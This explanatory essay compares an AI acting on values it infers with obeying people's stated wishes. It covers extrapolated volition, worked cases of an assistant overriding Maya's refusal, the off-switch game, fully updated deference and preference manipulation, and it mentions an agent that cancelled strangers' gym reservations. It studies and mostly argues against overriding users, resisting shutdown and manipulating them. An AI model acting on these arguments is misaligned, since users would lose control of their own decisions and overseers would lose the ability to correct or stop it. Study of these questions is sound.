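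But the cases that most need extrapolation are the hardest to approximate. Predicting whether Maya would come to love teaching after twenty years might require a model detailed enough to have something like her feelings. Yudkowsky acknowledges a version of this problem when he says he wants the extrapolated volition to care about conscious experiences without being conscious itself, but has no good idea how to achieve that. Until somebody finds a way, a cautious system would have to use cruder models and accept more uncertainty about what people would want.

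### Yudkowsky's later account

Yudkowsky later described the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. He presents it as the ideal aim for a superintelligence whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. He advises against it for a first attempt, because even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. He says the first very capable AI should carry out limited tasks instead. In the 2023 addition about parliaments, he says that trying to build the full proposal was probably never a good move for humans at their present level of intelligence.

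For a single person, this version has three main parts: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. Arbital notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Leo's problem centres on the same question, so giving him more self-control would mean taking a side.

The page is more practical about contradictory preferences. It imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and it suggests several ways to help:

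- Give them whichever topping they would pick if offered all three at once.
- Measure which one they would enjoy most.
- Let them choose for themselves, and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences go round in a circle. If the answer depends heavily on how someone explains this to them, use one of the other methods.

The page adds that a vegetarian should not get pepperoni, even if it would taste best to them. Enjoyment can therefore be a reason to pick one topping the person accepts over another, but not a reason to overrule their refusal to eat meat.

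## When inferred values and stated wishes disagree

Suppose an AI assistant predicts that a vegetarian would, after a few years of reading and argument, be glad to have started eating meat again. Today she refuses the pepperoni pizza. The assistant can respect her refusal or act on its prediction, for instance by not mentioning that the sauce contains beef. The argument for acting on the prediction goes like this:

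1. What people say is fallible evidence of what they value.
2. A superintelligent system can infer what they value more accurately.
3. Helping someone means serving what they value.
4. So when the inference and the person's words conflict, the system should act on the inference.

The stocking shoppers and the swapped photographs show that what people say can be wrong, but a system doesn't have to rely on the first thing someone says. Fred's request for box A was poor evidence of what he wanted, but if someone told him where the diamond was, his answer would be very good evidence. To justify overriding people, a system has to be more accurate about what they want than they are after hearing everything it can usefully tell them, which is a much stronger requirement than being more accurate than a hasty request.

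### Whether anyone could check the system's accuracy

A system has to choose between its inference and what someone says they want only when the two disagree, and its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to those cases. Suppose a system is right about 95% of Maya's yes-or-no preferences, Maya is right about 90% of them, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when only Maya is wrong (9.5% of the time) or only the system is wrong (4.5%), so the system is right in about 68% of their disagreements. It is still a better judge than Maya in those cases, but overruling her would be a mistake about 32% of the time, compared with the 5% error rate its overall accuracy suggests.

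Someone would also have to measure these percentages, but there is no list of Maya's true values to check a system against. The obvious substitute is to record the system's inference about what she wants, give her the relevant facts and time to think, and see whether she comes to agree with it. This is a good test, and a system that passed it thousands of times would deserve a lot of trust.

But the test measures how well the system predicts what people say after reflection. It supports acting on the inference when there is no time to ask, or when the person would agree once they heard the explanation. It can't show that the system is right about someone who has reflected and still rejects the inference, because the test defines that person's answer as correct. To claim accuracy in that case, the system's makers would need another standard for what people value, and observation alone can't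 supply one.

### Acting or asking

Even if the system's accuracy were known, acting on the inference wouldn't always be best. Maya has told her assistant to hold off on all job offers. Taking that instruction into account, the assistant infers that she really wants the teaching job and would want it to accept before another candidate does. Suppose accepting is worth 10 points to her if the inference is right and −30 if it is wrong, because she would have to get out of a signed contract. Doing nothing is worth 0, and interrupting her to ask subtracts 1 point.

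If the inference is right 90% of the time, the average results are:

- **Accept without asking:** (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 30) = 6
- **Ask, if Maya is never wrong about what she wants:** (0.9 × 10) − 1 = 8
- **Ask, if Maya gives the wrong answer 20% of the time:** (0.9 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 30) − 1 = 5.6

If Maya is that fallible, the assistant should accept the job without asking her. But suppose the assistant is overconfident, and its inferences in cases like this are right only 70% of the time.

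| What the assistant does | Inference right 90% of the time | Inference right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts without asking | 6 | −2 |
| Asks, and Maya is never wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Asks, and Maya is wrong 20% of the time | 5.6 | 2.8 |

If the assistant doesn't ask the fallible Maya, it gains 0.4 points if its estimate of its own accuracy is right and loses 4.8 if its true accuracy is 70%. Skipping the question makes sense only if the assistant is at least about 92% sure that its own, higher estimate is right.

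The result depends on the numbers. If Maya would lose only 2 points from a mistake, the assistant could reasonably go ahead even at 70%. People accept this in everyday life, and would find it unbearable if an assistant asked permission to correct every spelling mistake. The case for asking is strongest when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

### A refusal as evidence and as a right

Suppose the assistant asks, and Maya says no. If her answer is only evidence, the assistant should update its estimate and then do whatever looks best. Her "no" lowers its estimate of the chance that she wants the job from 90% to 69%. Accepting the job would now leave her 2.3 points worse off on average, so the assistant should not accept it.

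If the chance starts at 95%, her "no" lowers it only to 83%, and accepting is still worth 3 points on average. The assistant should therefore accept the job, although she has just told it not to. It would have had no reason to ask her, since no answer could have changed its decision. A system that treats refusals purely as evidence will override them whenever its confidence starts above about 92%.

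Many people would say that the assistant has done something wrong here even if its estimate is perfect. When Maya refuses, she gives information about what she wants, but she also withholds permission. In many countries a competent adult can refuse medical treatment for reasons the doctors think are bad, and the doctors must respect the refusal. If Maya has a similar right over her career, the assistant needs her agreement, not just a high probability that she would be better off.

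Respecting that right lowers the average score. At 95% accuracy, accepting without asking is worth 8 points on average, while asking the fallible Maya and obeying her answer is worth 6.3. Someone who defends her right to refuse has to either accept this loss or argue that the points leave out the value Maya places on being in charge of her own life. That argument is often correct, but it makes her right depend on how much she cares about being in charge, so a system could overrule someone who didn't care much about deciding for themselves.

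Philosophers call interfering with someone for their own good *paternalism*. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Joel Feinberg later distinguished *soft* paternalism, which stops people from doing what they haven't knowingly chosen, from *hard* paternalism, which overrules an informed and voluntary choice.

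Stopping Fred from taking the empty box would be soft paternalism, and few people object to it when there is no chance to explain. If Leo has thought about his diet and decided to eat the cake, taking it away would be hard paternalism. If his sister hides the cake because he asked her to that afternoon, she is carrying out his own decision, though he may not see it that way in the evening.

The right to refuse also has limits. It doesn't cover Fred's plan to kill Steve, because that isn't Fred's decision to make. It is weaker where other people share the cost, as with the security guard for Maya's building. Her neighbours could therefore reasonably adopt a rule that checks her answer against a brain scan, like the one in the free-rider experiment. A young child or a person with severe dementia may not understand a decision well enough for a refusal to settle it.

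### Hearing "no" more readily than "yes"

Yudkowsky thinks that a friend's informed "no" should be final, and that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He compares someone who goes further to a politician who claims to be carrying out a person's will while that person protests. He allows exceptions, such as between parents and children.

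For a superintelligent system, he instead sets a higher standard for acting than for preventing, as with the cheesecakes. The system should be "conservative about saying 'yes', and listen carefully for 'no'".

The "no" in this rule comes from the person's extrapolated self, who might tell them, "Wait! Stop! You're going to predictably regret that!", so it can conflict with what the person wants now. If Maya wants to quit her job and sail around the world, and a wiser version of her would object, a system that listens carefully for "no" might stop her. Although the rule protects people from a system's ambitious plans for them, it doesn't prevent the system from blocking their own.

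A system could avoid this by giving the same priority to a refusal from the real Maya. It would need strong evidence before acting on her behalf, and an informed "no" from her would be enough to stop it. The extrapolated Maya's objection to the voyage would then be a reason to warn her, as Mill's bystander warns the man at the risky bridge.

### The off-switch game

A system that respects refusals also has to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to allow this. Their game is a small version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so the robot wants whatever the human wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot has three options:

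- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can announce its plan and wait, and the human then lets it proceed or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let *U* be the value of the planned action to the human. If the human always makes the right decision, waiting is worth the average of *U* when it is positive and 0 when it is not:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is never smaller than the right, which is the best the robot can do by itself. With Maya's figures, and no penalty for waiting, the robot gets 6 points by accepting the job immediately and 9 by waiting, because she stops it in the cases that would lose her 30. So it gains 3 points by leaving the switch alone. The robot doesn't have to be modest, because any real doubt about whether the action is good gives it a reason to wait.

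The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If Maya gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6 points and the robot still waits. At 30%, waiting is worth 5.4, so the robot acts at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they derived

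gain from waiting = *σ*² × responsiveness − |*μ*| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human becomes, on average, to let the robot proceed as the action gets better. If the human pressed the switch at random, responsiveness would be zero. The robot would then learn nothing about the action from being switched off, so it would have no reason to wait for the human's decision.

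A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, even though the formula seems to suggest making robots very uncertain. In the simulations, this loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It criticised the bell curve and the noisy-choice model of human error as typically unrealistic.

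### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about *U* from that source, and then decide for itself.

A brain scanner would be a source of this kind. If the assistant could read Maya's preferences perfectly, it would average 9 points by acting on the reading, compared with 6.6 by letting Maya decide, since she makes mistakes. Her veto, which used to help, would now lower the average by 2.4 points. If the assistant expected to have the scanner next week, it might also have a reason to stop her from switching the assistant off today.

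*Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection. An uncertain AI defers to people because they know something it doesn't, but a capable AI would do better by learning what they know and then acting on its own. Once it has learned all it can, or foresees that it will, it has no reason to defer. The essay concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would then resist shutdown as much as one with a fixed goal would.

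If the AI had learned people's values correctly, this would matter only to those who think people have a right to decide anyway. But its way of learning might be wrong. A system that had confused Maya's taste in restaurants with her hopes of getting a table would become surer of its mistake as it scanned her more, and would take her protests as signs of poor judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has decided to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it might accept correction about that, but not about the paperclips.

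The essay considers several repairs and finds a problem with each:

- **Make the AI believe that it can't learn people's values by watching them.** It then has no reason to think their decisions reflect those values, so it has no reason to defer to them.
- **Make it believe that people's actions are fairly good under every goal it still considers possible.** The AI could probably find actions that are even better under all of them.
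- **Give it doubts that no evidence can resolve.** Once it has nothing left to learn, it will weigh the remaining possibilities by their probabilities and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

An AI would also have a reason to resist changes to how it learns, the same reason it would resist changes to a fixed goal. The essay suggests that we still lack an AI that expects its own reasoning about values to go wrong, even after it has allowed for that possibility. Nobody had found a satisfactory way to build this expectation into an AI.

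The objection is convincing against designs in which uncertainty is the AI's only reason to defer. Later researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make AI systems *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept shutdown and correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of altering a goal so that the AI shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, and neither prevents nor causes the press. An extension covers any new AI systems that the AI creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a few separate scores instead of one overall goal, and penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. It proves that this is enough to make the AI corrigible in a version of the off-switch game.

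Under these designs, telling the AI to stop is more like exercising a right, because the instruction applies even when the AI is confident in its own judgement. The proofs apply to simple formal models, so they don't show that developers can train a large model to behave this way. But they do show that an AI can accept correction without being unsure what people want.

### When the system changes what people want

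A system that can predict how people will respond can often influence them, and may come to "infer" preferences it helped to create. The discussion of overriding people has so far left this out by assuming that their preferences stay the same while the system studies them.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this problem mathematically. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it +100 each time. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will choose to convert him if the interaction lasts at least three rounds.

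It is hard to say which of Bob's two selves should judge the outcome. The table shows what happens under five of the eight rules compared.

| Whose judgement the system follows | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | It converts him, because he will rate the later rounds highly |
| Bob's at the start | It leaves him alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
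| Bob's at the end | It converts him even if there is only one round |
| One version of Bob that the designers consider correct | It depends on which version they choose |
| Every possible Bob's, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | It does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues class extrapolated volition as an example of the fourth rule. They propose the fifth, but admit that it can be too cautious to be useful. A system that follows it would never talk someone out of a conspiracy theory if the believer would object.

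Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in their example could also describe piano practice, which Bob hates at first and later loves, and that most people would then be much happier for the system to encourage him. The mathematics can be identical for manipulation and education, so a system can't tell them apart from the ratings alone.

Following someone's original wishes doesn't prevent an AI system from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. To serve this ambition, an AI system encourages him to become one, but he then hates the life. If the system still followed his original wish, it would keep encouraging him, and he would be miserable.

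Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. It rules out slow manipulation, but a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which people click on now and resent later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each one either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

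Influence also undermines the natural defence of overriding people, which is that they were glad of it afterwards. If the system can affect how they feel afterwards, their gratitude is weak evidence that it was right. Testing the system's accuracy would require comparing its predictions with the judgements of people it had not tried to persuade.

A system connected to the brain could change preferences more directly. Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of 15 patients as they made risky decisions. Each patient's preference for risk was strongly correlated with slow rhythms in the orbitofrontal cortex. When the researchers stimulated this area, patients took fewer risks and responded faster, with no general decline in decision-making.

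In *Stimulation of the human ventral tegmental area increases strategic betting* (2025), researchers stimulated part of the dopamine system instead. People became less inclined to repeat their previous bet and followed the actual value of the options more closely. Someone could see this as removing a bias that hid people's real preferences. The fall in risk-taking is harder to see that way, because people usually consider disliking risk a matter of taste.

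Both studies used gambling tasks. They show that researchers can already shift the kind of preference an assistant might try to learn, but not that stimulation can change what a person cares about most. If Maya wore a device that both measured and stimulated her brain, and her appetite for risk changed, the preferences it recorded would partly be effects of its own stimulation. The Parkinson's patient's doctors dealt with a similar problem by asking him, while his stimulator was off, what he wanted.

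### Consent and mental privacy

Comparing someone's brain data with their words requires collecting that data, which lawmakers have started to regulate. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes as not legally binding. It covers products from design to disposal and calls for free and informed consent. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), it protects neural data and other information that could reveal mental states. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that the Recommendation warns of products that can influence behaviour or make people dependent on them.

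Chile acted earlier, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, a company that sells EEG headsets. José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief on the winning side, describes the case in *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026). Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought a headset and chosen the free licence. He couldn't access his own recordings, and the privacy policy let Emotiv keep them and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. The court found that Emotiv had failed to protect his data, even though he had accepted the policy.

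The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case (Antonopoulos, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*). States have moved faster. Pluribus News counted five state laws in *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*, and Delaware added a sixth in September 2026.

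| State | What its law does |
|---|---|
| Colorado and California (2024) | Extend consumer privacy protections for sensitive data to neural data |
| Connecticut (2025) | Generally bars companies from processing neural data unless this is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents |
| Montana (2025) | Requires express consent for collection, for use in marketing or research, and for disclosure |
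| Vermont (2026) | Recognises rights to mental privacy, to freedom of thought and to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity |
| Delaware (2026, in force from January 2027) | Requires people to opt in before a company processes their neural data |

Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls Montana's rules the most extensive of the state laws at that time. Vermont's are broader in principle but less developed. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) also recognises rights to change one's decisions about neurotechnology and to be protected from unauthorised alterations to mental functions "critical to personality". It leaves the definitions and any further protections to a report due in January 2027.

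Most of these laws apply to data from the nervous system, which limits their effect on an AI system that infers what people want. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data alone is not enough because companies can learn so much about people's mental activity from other data. An assistant might work out Maya's attitude to teaching from her messages, her searches and how long she hesitates over an email. Montana's law expressly excludes information that companies infer from physical signs of neural activity. Delaware goes further and treats an inference from other data as sensitive if someone uses it to reveal or identify a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

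Agreeing to a recording is also different from agreeing to what a system does with it. Maya might let a headset measure her brain activity to choose music for her, but not want an assistant to use the same data to accept a job for her. Muñoz argues for regulating neural data by how people use it instead of where it comes from, which fits this problem better. For decisions that matter, the assistant would need Maya's permission for that kind of action, and she would have to be able to withdraw it.

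### What developers tell current systems to do

AI developers already have to tell their models how to treat requests and the aims behind them. Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what someone wants, taking requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If someone asks Claude to fix a bug, they probably want the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If they want the bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is poor, Claude can say so but should then do it their way.

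When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and generally to favour autonomy. Claude's constitution also uses a mild form of idealisation, in which people's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Claude can therefore write code for someone who has no wish to learn programming, but should be more careful with someone who has said they want to improve.

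OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, takes much the same approach in its 2025 versions. It says models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and ask questions when the meaning is unclear and a mistake would be serious. If a request seems to work against the user's broader goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also forbids its models to manipulate users or pursue aims of their own.

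Both companies let a model infer people's aims to interpret a request or raise a concern. Their models may also refuse to help, for example when a request would harm someone else. But refusing a request from Maya is very different from making a change to her life that she has rejected. Under either document, an assistant that infers she wants the teaching job should tell her that the offer may expire, ask whether to accept it, and wait if she says to.

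Anthropic's constitution also addresses the problem behind fully updated deference. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, whether or not Claude is uncertain about its own judgement. A model that followed this instruction would let people stop it even when it was sure they were wrong. Whether a model follows it depends on how well the training works. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations shows that a system can pursue a user's aim in a way the user never approved.
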